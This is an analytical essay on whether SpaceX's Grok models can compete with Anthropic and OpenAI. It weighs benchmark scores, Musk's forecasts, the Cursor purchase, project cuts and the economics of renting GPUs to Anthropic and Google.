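In the month when Musk renamed the chat, independent tests put Grok close to the top. On 12 August, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored 62 and 63. Grok 4.6 had gained five points over Grok 4.5 in just over a month. At that pace, gaining the two points needed to match Claude Opus 5's score would take about two weeks.

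These scores don't fit well with a literal reading of the chat name. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) advertised "frontier intelligence" on several coding and office benchmarks in the same month that Musk wrote "can't compete". He may have renamed the chat before the release, when SpaceX's newest model was Grok 4.5. Even that model had 56 points, a modest six fewer than Fable 5.

However, the August index may have understated the gap, because at least one of its tests had become too easy to separate the best models. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on version 2.1, level with the leaders. On the harder version 3.0, it scored 26% according to SpaceX's own table, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored about 34%.

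Around the end of October, Artificial Analysis switched to a harder index of nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Grok 4.6 scores 31 on it, below the median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. The drop from 61 on the previous index doesn't mean the model got worse. Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who tracks the index, warns that scores on different versions of the index may differ because of new tests as well as changes in the models.

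Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, ranked first with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026). That is 34 points above Grok 4.6, but Grok 4.6 dates from August, and SpaceX had since released Grok 4.7, its newest generally available model, on 21 September. The table shows SpaceX's published results for Grok 4.7. The AA-Briefcase score is a chess-style rating, and the other scores are percentages.

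| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software engineering) | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0 | 64.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (long office tasks) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 20.3 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
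| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (legal work) | 15.8 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 48.5 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7 beats Fable 5.1 on three of the seven tests and loses on four, by the most on the command-line tasks. SpaceX chose the tests, so Grok might do worse on an independent selection. The main comparison with OpenAI uses GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the newer GPT-6 Astra, although a separate chart shows Grok 4.7 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on professional tasks.

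The results fall short of what Musk had promised. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available then, still does better than Grok 4.7 on two of the tests SpaceX chose.

The table also allows a rough estimate of Grok 4.7's score on the harder index. According to Raschka, AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of version 5.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10%. The index converts the Briefcase rating to a 0-to-1 scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so Grok 4.7's gain of 111 rating points over Grok 4.6 adds about 0.8 index points. Its gain on Terminal-Bench adds about 1.8, so the two tests, which make up a quarter of the index, add about 2.6 points in total.

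If the other three quarters improved at the same rate, Grok 4.7 would score about 41, which is 24 points below Fable 5.2. This estimate is based on only two tests, and it may be too high because SpaceX ran Grok 4.7 at a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6.

These points are hard to convert into months because the new index is too new to show how fast scores rise on it. Fable 5.1, which beat Grok 4.7 on most of the tests in SpaceX's table, was available by 21 September. Judged by release dates, Grok was therefore at least two months behind Anthropic when the Times published its article on 23 November. SpaceX had planned to give some Grok Bot users access to Grok 4.8 in mid-November, but neither that model nor Grok 5 was known to be generally available by early December.

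### Whether Grok could compete from behind

A company can still win customers despite a gap of a few months, especially if its product is cheap. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. In August, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 also needed about half as many steps as Claude Opus 5 to finish long office tasks. Sonali Basak, chief investment strategist at the investment platform iCapital, told Axios that a company doesn't need the best and most expensive model to succeed.

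An average score can also hide what a model is good at. Artificial Analysis cautions that its index may not apply directly to every use. A law firm choosing from SpaceX's table would pick Grok 4.7, whose score on legal work is almost three times that of Fable 5.1.

Grok had also recovered from a weak position before. In May, Krietzberg wrote in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* that the Anthropic rental suggested xAI might be "waving the white flag", but concluded that it was "more of an A.I. pivot than a surrender". By August, Grok 4.6 was within two points of the leader and 23 points above Grok 4.3, so a claim in May that Grok was finished would have looked wrong, at least on benchmarks.

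Sceptics can reply that the leaders keep improving too. Even in August, John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he wouldn't say SpaceX and Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios added that the leading developers had more capable models they had not yet released. If so, public scores understated their lead, which is consistent with Grok's weaker position in November.

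Tejas Dessai, research director at the fund company Global X, went further in May and told Krietzberg that the race to develop models "might already be over". If so, a company that was behind would have little chance of catching up. But Dessai saw the rental as SpaceX putting more effort into the part of its AI business that was working, not as a retreat.

Customer figures support this reading better than the benchmarks do. Krietzberg cites a survey of 260,000 Americans in which 6% paid for ChatGPT and 0.174% paid for Grok, or about 34 ChatGPT customers for every Grok customer. Grok's downloads had also fallen by more than half from a peak of 20 million in January, but Grok began letting users digitally undress people that month, so the peak was a poor guide to lasting demand. Both figures predate Grok 4.5, and better models may have attracted some customers since. But the gap in paying users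 was far larger than any gap in August's index scores.

This could explain why Musk wrote "can't compete" in a month when Grok was close to the top of the index. A model with excellent scores but few paying users is not competitive by the standard he gave staff, revenue per GPU. If this is what he meant, the chat name was an admission that SpaceX could not sell Grok well enough, not that its engineers could not build a good model.

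## The reading that Musk was pressing staff to catch up

Musk could have believed that Grok was losing and still have been trying to win. On this reading, he meant the chat name as a taunt and the warning about wasted GPUs as a threat, both to make the engineers work harder.

If Musk had given up on Grok, he would have had little reason to criticize how the engineers used their chips. He controls how many they get, so he could have taken most of them away and rented them out. Calling waste a betrayal of the team also implies that the team has something left to achieve. He tied that charge to the company being behind its competitors, which makes most sense if he expected the chips to help it catch up.

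But a manager who is winding down a unit also watches its costs. SpaceX could have used the weekly GPU reviews to direct chips to the most promising Grok projects, or to find spare ones for tenants. Musk's tone fits either purpose, so the better evidence is whether SpaceX was moving people, money and chips towards Grok or away from it.

### The vow in May and the forecasts since

In late May, the SpaceX prospectus revealed how much Anthropic was paying to use Colossus, which raised doubts about Musk's own AI plans. He replied on X that he would "never give up" and that it remained to be seen whether xAI would be the best, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. He wrote that SpaceX had achieved nothing of note after three years and that people had written it off after six, so readers should see where xAI stood in three more years.

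Musk made this vow about three months before he renamed the chat and a few weeks before SpaceX sold shares to the public, when he had good reason to sound determined. The vow is therefore weak evidence of his mood in August. Its three-year horizon is more useful, because someone who thought catching up might take until 2029 could write "can't compete" in 2026 without having changed his mind.

He was much more impatient in his forecasts for individual models. The table combines dates he gave on a 4 August earnings call (transcript published by SpaceX, 2026) with later predictions reported in IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

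| Date | Forecast | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Grok 4.6 out "probably next week" | Artificial Analysis had tested it by 12 August |
| 4 August | Grok 4.7 out in three or four weeks | Released on 21 September, about three weeks late |
| 4 August | Grok 5 out before the end of 2026 | No general release known |
| Mid-September | Grok 4.8 to finish training within the week | Still in reinforcement learning in November |
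| 14 September | Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and Grok 5 might beat everything | Too early to judge |
| 10 November | Grok 5 to pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | Falls due between 10 January and 10 February 2027 |

Musk may have meant only pretraining by "finish training" in September, so that forecast may not have been as wrong as it looks. Still, his dates tend to slip by weeks, and the forecasts are better evidence of what he wanted than of what the engineers could do. They show that in September and November, after the chat was given its name, he was still publicly committing the engineers to beating Anthropic.

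The November forecast was also less ambitious than the September one. Anthropic already had a stronger model than Opus 5.5, so Grok 5 could pass Opus 5.5 on schedule and still not be the best model. Musk may have lowered his goal, or he may have named Opus 5.5 only because he was comparing Grok 4.8 with it that day.

### Buying Cursor

SpaceX's largest investment in catching up was its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which it completed in August, the same month as the chat name. The price was almost five times its AI segment's capital spending in all of 2025. Grok was weak at coding, and Cursor had data on how programmers work with AI. SpaceX had already used Cursor's coding data to improve Grok 4.5, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. On the August call, Gwynne Shotwell, another SpaceX executive, said the company looked forward to combining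 the two firms' engineering teams.

The newsletter writer Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX paid in shares. The purchase therefore gave away part of the company but did not use cash that could have bought GPUs. The price was still enormous for a business with no obvious role in renting out data centres.

Cursor also brought paying customers. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, included its contribution in his forecast that SpaceX's annualised revenue would reach $100 billion by December. The purchase therefore suits an owner who cares more about revenue per GPU than about having the best model. But even that owner would be trying to earn more from his own AI products, which is hard to reconcile with having given up on them.

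Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, reports that SpaceX had also discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train Grok. These were only discussions, and in Europe a failed company can't sell data it never had the right to sell. But the discussions show that SpaceX was still looking for ways to improve the model in September.

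Spending on data centres is weaker evidence of Musk's intentions. SpaceX put about $15.8 billion into AI computing infrastructure from April to June, and it has announced $74 billion more for sites in Arizona and Texas. SpaceX can use the same building to train Grok or rent it to a tenant, so these sums don't show which use Musk preferred.

### The projects SpaceX cut

Between September and November, SpaceX closed or reduced three AI projects. Ehsan thinks the first two cuts point to "a narrower Grok", with talent focused on the one model that might eventually earn back the cost of its chips. This reading fits one of the three cuts well, but the other two only partly.

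SpaceX closed the AI companions in September. Musk had promoted the project himself, so the closure suggests that he was serious about setting priorities. It removed a distraction from Grok's main model, but it isn't clear that the model gained anything, because the accounts don't give the number of people who worked on the companions or their next jobs.

Digital Optimus, an AI office-worker project that SpaceX ran with Tesla, is the best example of SpaceX concentrating on Grok. In the early stages the AI played the video games Diablo and League of Legends, according to IT之家, presumably because games, like office software, are operated through a screen. The team fell short of Musk's expectations, and in the autumn its Tesla engineers moved to work on Grok's core model and its coding abilities.

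This transfer put more people on the work where Grok most needed to improve. It may also have filled gaps. Free Malaysia Today reported in May that the researchers and engineers who left after the February acquisition included people from Grok's coding team and from the group that built the infrastructure for new models. The number of Tesla engineers is unknown, so it is unclear whether they made up for those losses. SpaceX also had not abandoned the idea of an AI that does office work, since it already had Grok Bot.

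The Grok Imagine cut in November was different because engineers who have lost their jobs can't help Grok catch up. The Information reported that SpaceX had laid off around 60 people who worked on Imagine, most of the team. Nicolls's stated reason, matching resources to business priorities, sounds more like a plan to move people to more important work.

钛媒体 reported in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a short Chinese news item from 13 November, that SpaceX had kept a few employees to run Imagine and that the tool remained open to users. Its sources said the AI unit was now directing resources to coding tools and Grok Bot. If so, the cut narrowed the company's focus, though it also left the unit with about 60 fewer people. SpaceX may have decided that image specialists would be of little use on a coding model, or it may have wanted to save the money spent on their salaries.

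About five weeks before the layoffs became public, SpaceX chose Midjourney, an outside supplier, to do some of this work for Grok Bot. Dellinger (2026), in *Grok Bot Is Now a Model Router*, described the change as part of a pivot towards AI infrastructure, but saw no indication that SpaceX would stop developing its own model. Using an outside image generator while keeping its own language model is a sensible way for SpaceX to concentrate on Grok's core. Sending other Grok Bot work to Claude, a rival language model, fits this explanation less well.

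Losing the Imagine team also had a drawback. Musk had said in September that Grok 4.7's multimodal performance, meaning its handling of images and other material besides text, still needed fixing. Making pictures and interpreting them are different tasks, but some of the people SpaceX laid off probably knew enough about images to help.

### How much capacity SpaceX keeps for Grok

On the August call, Musk gave a figure that is more useful than Johnsen's assurance that SpaceX had not given up on its own AI services. John Hodulik, an analyst at UBS, asked how much of the capacity arriving in 2027 SpaceX would need to train Grok and how much it could lease to others. Musk expected the share used for training to fall over time and put it at "maybe 10%".

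SpaceX planned to build so quickly that training could get many more chips even as its share of compute fell. On the same call, Musk said he expected more than 2 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026 and closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. Ten per cent of 10 gigawatts would give training 1 gigawatt, as much as SpaceX had for all purposes at the end of March 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company raised its target in October to at least 13 gigawatts, which would leave about 1.3 gigawatts for training. Even at 5 gigawatts, training would get about 500 megawatts, more than the whole of Colossus 1.

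These figures depend on construction targets that SpaceX may miss and on Musk's rough guess at a percentage. They also leave out what competitors will have by then. SpaceX could train Grok on more chips than ever and still give Anthropic a larger increase through the rentals, in which case Grok might fall further behind.

The size of the models also suggests that training was getting more compute. Grok 4.5 was built on a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, while Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion. If the two designs are otherwise similar, Grok 4.8 needs about two-thirds more computation to train on the same amount of text. SpaceX is unlikely to have started such an expensive model if it had been giving Grok too few chips, although it may have decided to do so well before August.

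Musk's 10% leaves out some of SpaceX's own computing, because the other 90% includes running Grok for its users as well as renting to tenants. He didn't divide the 90% between them, but the rents allow a rough estimate of the tenants' share. Anthropic's eventual $3.1 billion a month would cover about 370,000 chips at the roughly $8,400 a month that Google pays for each GPU, and Google's 110,000 bring the total to about 480,000. Musk has said that the company added more than a million AI chips after building the first Colossus, according to IT之家, so the two tenants might have a little under half of those.

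The real share could be quite different. Anthropic rents many older chips at Colossus 1, which probably cost less, so its payments may cover more than 370,000 chips. SpaceX also has other tenants and keeps adding chips. But if the estimate is roughly right, SpaceX still had several hundred thousand GPUs for its own products and smaller customers, enough for a serious attempt to catch up.

### Where the freed chips went

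None of the accounts reports whether the chips freed by the cuts went to Grok's core model or to tenants. The closest evidence is the Chinese item's remark that resources were moving to coding tools and Grok Bot, but "resources" could mean staff, money or chips.

The timing fits either destination for the chips. In the months when SpaceX was cutting projects, it needed chips for Google and Anthropic as well as for training Grok 4.8 and preparing Grok 5.

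The cuts may not have freed many GPUs. Imagine was still running, so SpaceX still needed GPUs to make pictures for users and could reassign only those the team had used to develop new versions. Digital Optimus engineers who moved to the core model may have brought their chips with them. Even if every freed chip went to Anthropic or Google, Grok could have received more from the new machines arriving at Colossus 2. To show whether Musk was moving chips to or from Grok's core team, SpaceX would have to disclose how many GPUs the team had before September and after November.

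## Whether renting earns more per chip than Grok

SpaceX may have rented out so many GPUs because tenants would pay more for them than Grok could earn. If so, renting was the better use of those chips, whatever Musk thought of his engineers. Several analysts favour renting, including Nicolas Owens of Morningstar, whom IT之家 cites. Sean Cray of Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez in July that the rentals gave SpaceX a path to profit in AI even if Grok didn't catch up soon.

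Ehsan argues that, by Musk's own measure of revenue per GPU, renting out GPUs earns more than using them for Grok until Grok catches up with its rivals. A rented GPU brings in cash every month, while one training a lagging model may bring in nothing. The argument is probably right for 2026, but the size of the advantage depends on which chips and costs one counts.

### What tenants pay for each GPU

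Google's fee of $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs comes to about $8,360 per GPU, or roughly $11.50 an hour, whether or not Google uses them. The fee also covers other equipment, so the GPU alone accounts for somewhat less.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, reports that Anthropic initially agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs. That is about $3,850 per GPU per month, less than half of Google's rate. The older chips at Colossus 1 probably explain much of the difference, and Anthropic was also renting more GPUs than Google.

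| Agreement | Monthly fee | GPUs | Fee per GPU | Earliest notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | About $3,850 | After three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything | Not published | Unknown | January and March 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 | About $8,360 | After 31 December 2026 |

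If Anthropic still pays $1.25 billion for its first 325,000 GPUs and the same rate as Google for the rest, it will have about 545,000 by December. Anthropic and Google would then have more than 600,000 between them, well above the 480,000 estimated from Google's price alone. If SpaceX's total is well over a million, it would still have several hundred thousand left.

Even the cheaper rate was far above what one analyst had expected. Before SpaceX published the price, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research that the Anthropic deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year. That is at most about $1,500 a month for each of the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. The actual price was more than two and a half times as high, which suggests that Anthropic was very short of chips.

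The $800 million a month that several outlets credit to the Times would put Google's rate at about $7,270 per GPU. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google paid a reduced fee through September while SpaceX was delivering the capacity, so the $800 million might date from then. But SpaceX has not published the reduced fee, and it can't have been $800 million a month throughout the third quarter. 杨 reports in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* that only two customers each supplied more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter. They were Anthropic and, probably, US government agencies counted together, so Google must have paid less than $1.46 billion for the quarter. The $920 million in the filings is the safer figure from October onwards.

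### Whether rentals made up over half of revenue

The Times's claim that the AI unit produces more than half of SpaceX's revenue was correct for the third quarter, when the AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.575 billion, or 52%. But the segment also includes Cursor, Grok and X, so rentals alone made up less than half of revenue.

Without the $608 million from Cursor, the segment's share falls to about 48%. Advertising brought in another $538 million, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Subtracting both leaves about $6.4 billion, or 44%, for rentals and Grok together.

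SpaceX calls its largest customer only "Customer B" in its filing. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic on 29 October, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026). The quarter's revenue can therefore be broken down further, assuming that SpaceX counts Cursor's income with its other AI services and not with advertising.

| Source of third-quarter revenue | Amount | Share |
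|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.03 billion | 34.5% |
| Other tenants, Grok and other AI services | $1.39 billion | 9.5% |
| Cursor | $0.61 billion | 4.2% |
| Advertising | $0.54 billion | 3.7% |
| Connectivity, mostly Starlink | $5.25 billion | 36.0% |
| Rockets and other space work | $1.77 billion | 12.1% |

Rentals therefore made up between 34.5% and 44% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Second-quarter figures help narrow this range. AI services and infrastructure brought in $2.194 billion that quarter (Lange, 2026, *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*), including $1.6 billion from rentals (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The other $594 million or so came from Grok and everything else in that category. If this income stayed the same in the third quarter, rentals brought in about $5.8 billion, or 40% of SpaceX's revenue.

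Renting's share of SpaceX's revenue should soon pass half. At the full rates, Anthropic and Google would pay about $12.1 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other income stayed at its third-quarter level, they would supply between 56% and 60% of revenue, and Anthropic alone about 45%. Because the full rate starts only in December, the rental share for the whole fourth quarter could be from about 49% to 60%. TechRadar's claim that renting brought in over half of SpaceX's income was wrong for the latest published quarter, but it may be true of the current one.

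### What Grok earns per GPU

SpaceX does not publish Grok's income or the number of GPUs it uses. The $594 million left over in the second quarter, about $200 million a month, is a generous estimate of Grok's income because it may include other paid services. If SpaceX used 100,000 GPUs to train and run Grok, each would have earned about $2,000 a month, roughly half of Anthropic's rate and a quarter of Google's. To match Anthropic's rate, SpaceX would have had to use only about 51,000 GPUs for Grok, less than a quarter of the number at Colossus 1.

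Grok may have earned more over the summer, and SpaceX credited wider use of Grok with part of the rise in its AI revenue. But even if all of the $1.39 billion in the table's second row came from Grok, and none from Google and the smaller tenants, Grok would have earned about $460 million a month, or about $1,500 for each of 300,000 GPUs. The gap between renting and Grok is therefore too wide for errors in these rough estimates to reverse, unless SpaceX kept far fewer chips for Grok than its known totals suggest.

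The average is low partly because demand is weak. Lange cites May data on web visits in which Grok ranked fifth of seven AI assistants and was losing share. It is also low because many of Grok's GPUs are training models and serve no customers. If only 20,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example answered users' questions, each of those would earn $10,000 a month, more than Google pays.

The right figure depends on the decision SpaceX is making. Judging the whole Grok business means counting the training chips, because without training there would be no Grok to sell. But an owner renting out 1,000 GPUs shouldn't take them from the 20,000 that serve paying users just because Grok's overall average is low.

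### The next chip and the next model

Musk's measure is an average, so it is a poor guide to what an extra chip would earn. If Grok already answers every user promptly, 1,000 more GPUs would add no revenue, but if it is turning users away, they could earn well above the average. An extra rented chip could also earn less than the current ones, because SpaceX may have to lower its price to find another customer.

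SpaceX could also easily look successful on this measure by giving up on research. In the example, it could rent out the 80,000 training GPUs at Google's price and collect about $670 million a month. Grok's own revenue per GPU would rise from $2,000 to $10,000 without any new customers. But Grok would stop improving, and its users would eventually leave for better models.

A fairer test compares the lost rent with what the new model might earn. If SpaceX trains a model on 100,000 GPUs for three months, it gives up about $2.5 billion in rent at Google's price. The model would have to earn that much extra over its life, after running costs, to match renting. Grok and the other AI services would earn slightly less than that in a year at the second quarter's pace, so Grok 5 would need to attract many more paying users.

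For a popular model, $2.5 billion is not much. Anthropic is preparing to pay SpaceX more than that every month, presumably because it expects Claude to earn more from the chips than they cost to rent. A company whose model is in demand therefore probably earns more per GPU than the company that rents it the chips. Renting out chips is the best choice for an owner whose own model sells poorly, but by Musk's measure, Grok would again be the better use of them if enough people paid for it.

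### How much of the rent is profit

SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, $2.37 billion of it from Starlink's segment, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. That leaves about $420 million for AI and rockets combined, on revenue of $9.3 billion. 杨 writes that the AI segment made its first profit that quarter. That profit could exceed $420 million if the rocket business lost money.

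The segment's revenue rose by about $6.7 billion from a year earlier, and its costs rose by $4.6 billion, about two-thirds as much. Some of the added costs were for Cursor and Grok, so the rental business may be more profitable than the segment as a whole, but SpaceX does not report the rental business's results separately.

Analysts who see renting as very profitable often mean cash profit, which leaves out the cost of buying the chips. Chkaiban expected more than $2.5 billion in cash profit on the $3 billion to $4 billion he thought Anthropic would pay. That measure makes sense for chips SpaceX has already bought, but not for new ones, which it has to pay for first. ZURB, a much less authoritative source, calls renting hardware a low-margin, capital-intensive business in which everyone competes on price. Renting could turn out to be very profitable during a shortage and become a low-margin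 business afterward.

The second-quarter accounts show how much the purchase cost matters. The AI segment reported $1.1 billion in adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out depreciation. Depreciation spreads the cost of chips and buildings over the years they are used. The segment's operating result, which includes depreciation, was a loss of $1.3 billion.

Lange reports that management told investors new spending on compute would pay for itself in less than a year. At Google's price, a GPU brings in about $100,000 a year, so the claim could hold if the chip, its share of the building, networking and power equipment, and the electricity to run it cost less than that in total. At Anthropic's June price, the limit would be about $46,000.

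Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* is far more optimistic. It uses a cost figure that SpaceX removed from its prospectus and calculates that the Anthropic deal would pay for the equipment in 2.2 months, even if the equipment cost twice that figure. If the calculation uses the full rent of $1.25 billion a month, the doubled cost is about $8,500 for each of the 325,000 GPUs. Nvidia's data centre chips generally sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so the removed figure probably leaves out much of what SpaceX spent.

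Morningstar also argues that the data centres have value even if nobody uses Grok, because a direct competitor was willing to rent them. That argument doesn't depend on this figure.

### What happens if a tenant leaves

Anthropic's October terms allow for up to $120.5 billion in payments, extending into 2029, but much less is certain. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that if Anthropic gave 90 days' notice as soon as its noncancelable periods ended, one agreement would finish in early April and the other at the end of May. Anthropic would then pay between $12 billion and $19 billion from December onwards, depending on how the two agreements divide the monthly fee.

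Google's contract also has a 90-day clause, so Ehsan was right to apply it to both tenants. If Google gave notice at the start of January, it would pay the full fee for about six months, or $5.5 billion of a possible $30 billion.

SpaceX presented the short notice as an advantage. In late May, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked the company whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements publicly. SpaceX replied that it did not substantially depend on them, partly because either party could end them and partly because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. A few days earlier, Musk had written that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, in case SpaceX needed the compute back.

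SpaceX has since become more dependent on Anthropic, which accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. The terms have also become less flexible. The May prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, mentioned only the 90 days' notice. The June version added an initial period of three months, and under the October agreements notice can't be given before 2027.

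The longer noncancelable periods protect SpaceX's income over the winter but stop it from taking the chips back for Grok. SpaceX accepted this while preparing to release Grok 5. Either it expected to have enough other GPUs, or it valued the rent more than being able to reclaim the rented ones. Both explanations fit the view that renting was the better use of these chips.

Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in July that customers could use the 90-day clause to leave for cheaper capacity. Anthropic has agreements with Nscale and Lambda, which also rent out GPUs, and was reportedly in talks with Meta about a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years. But the Meta deal would be worth at most about $420 million a month, less than a seventh of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX. Anthropic would need several suppliers of that size to replace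 Colossus by the spring.

A price cut seems more likely than a tenant leaving suddenly. Musk has acknowledged that Anthropic's lease might end or be renewed at a lower price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. If Google's rate fell by half, SpaceX would still receive about $4,200 per GPU, probably more than Grok earns. But that rate might not justify buying new chips.

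Companies that rent out GPUs often depend on a few customers. Lange notes that Oracle relies on OpenAI for much of its order backlog, and that CoreWeave has historically earned most of its revenue from Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX is better protected than CoreWeave because it also has income from Starlink and its rockets. Musk made this point in October, when he predicted that most of the 200 or more smaller GPU landlords would not survive because lenders had almost stopped financing companies without other substantial income. His warning also suggests that renting out GPUs is not reliably profitable. It has worked well for SpaceX partly because the company already owned many chips when the shortage was severe.

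### Whether the rentals help Anthropic more than SpaceX

The tenants' payments go to SpaceX, so Ehsan is slightly wrong to object that they fund rival models. The chips do help the tenants, though. Anthropic can use them to serve more users and spend the income on training better models. If SpaceX had refused, Anthropic would probably have found some chips elsewhere, but not as many or as soon.

In return, SpaceX gets money that it can spend on more chips. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year. That is more than half of what SpaceX would spend on AI equipment and buildings in a year at its third-quarter rate of $16.4 billion a quarter. Some of the rent goes on running costs, so SpaceX would have less than the full amount to spend on chips. Still, if management is right about the payback, a year's rent on one GPU would cover the price of another.

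SpaceX could therefore end up with more chips for Grok than if it had never rented any out, but it has to wait for the new ones while Anthropic uses the rented GPUs now. Renting them out is a bad choice for Grok if customers soon pick a leading model and stay with it for years, but SpaceX loses much less by waiting if they switch readily to whichever model is best or cheapest.

### Demand for the new data centres

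SpaceX plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas, about thirteen months of its AI capital spending at the third-quarter rate. It had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Analysts expect its total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, Gerut reports. SpaceX would have to pay for the data centres and repay the debt over many years, but its two largest tenants can leave with three months' notice.

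Musk replies that both tenants want more capacity, and he expects Anthropic to ask for 10 gigawatts. These are a seller's forecasts, not signed contracts, but Anthropic has already expanded its agreement from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month, which gives them some support. S&P Global (2026) wrote in August that management expected computing rentals to remain the largest source of growth in the near term.

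If a tenant left, others might replace some of the lost income. Reflection already rents chips at Colossus 2, and in July The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was in talks to supply the Pentagon with capacity that could be worth billions of dollars, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Cray thought other companies would probably be interested too, because they were racing to secure compute.

Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues that the boom in AI investment ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. SpaceX's largest tenants can keep paying their rent only if enough of their own customers keep paying them. A fall in that demand would hurt several possible tenants at once, and replacing Anthropic would be much harder than SpaceX suggested in its letter to the regulator.

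Because SpaceX has its own models, it could use empty buildings in Arizona and Texas for Grok. But Grok would first have to earn far more than it does now. At about $200 million a month, it would take roughly 31 years to bring in $74 billion, before subtracting the cost of electricity.
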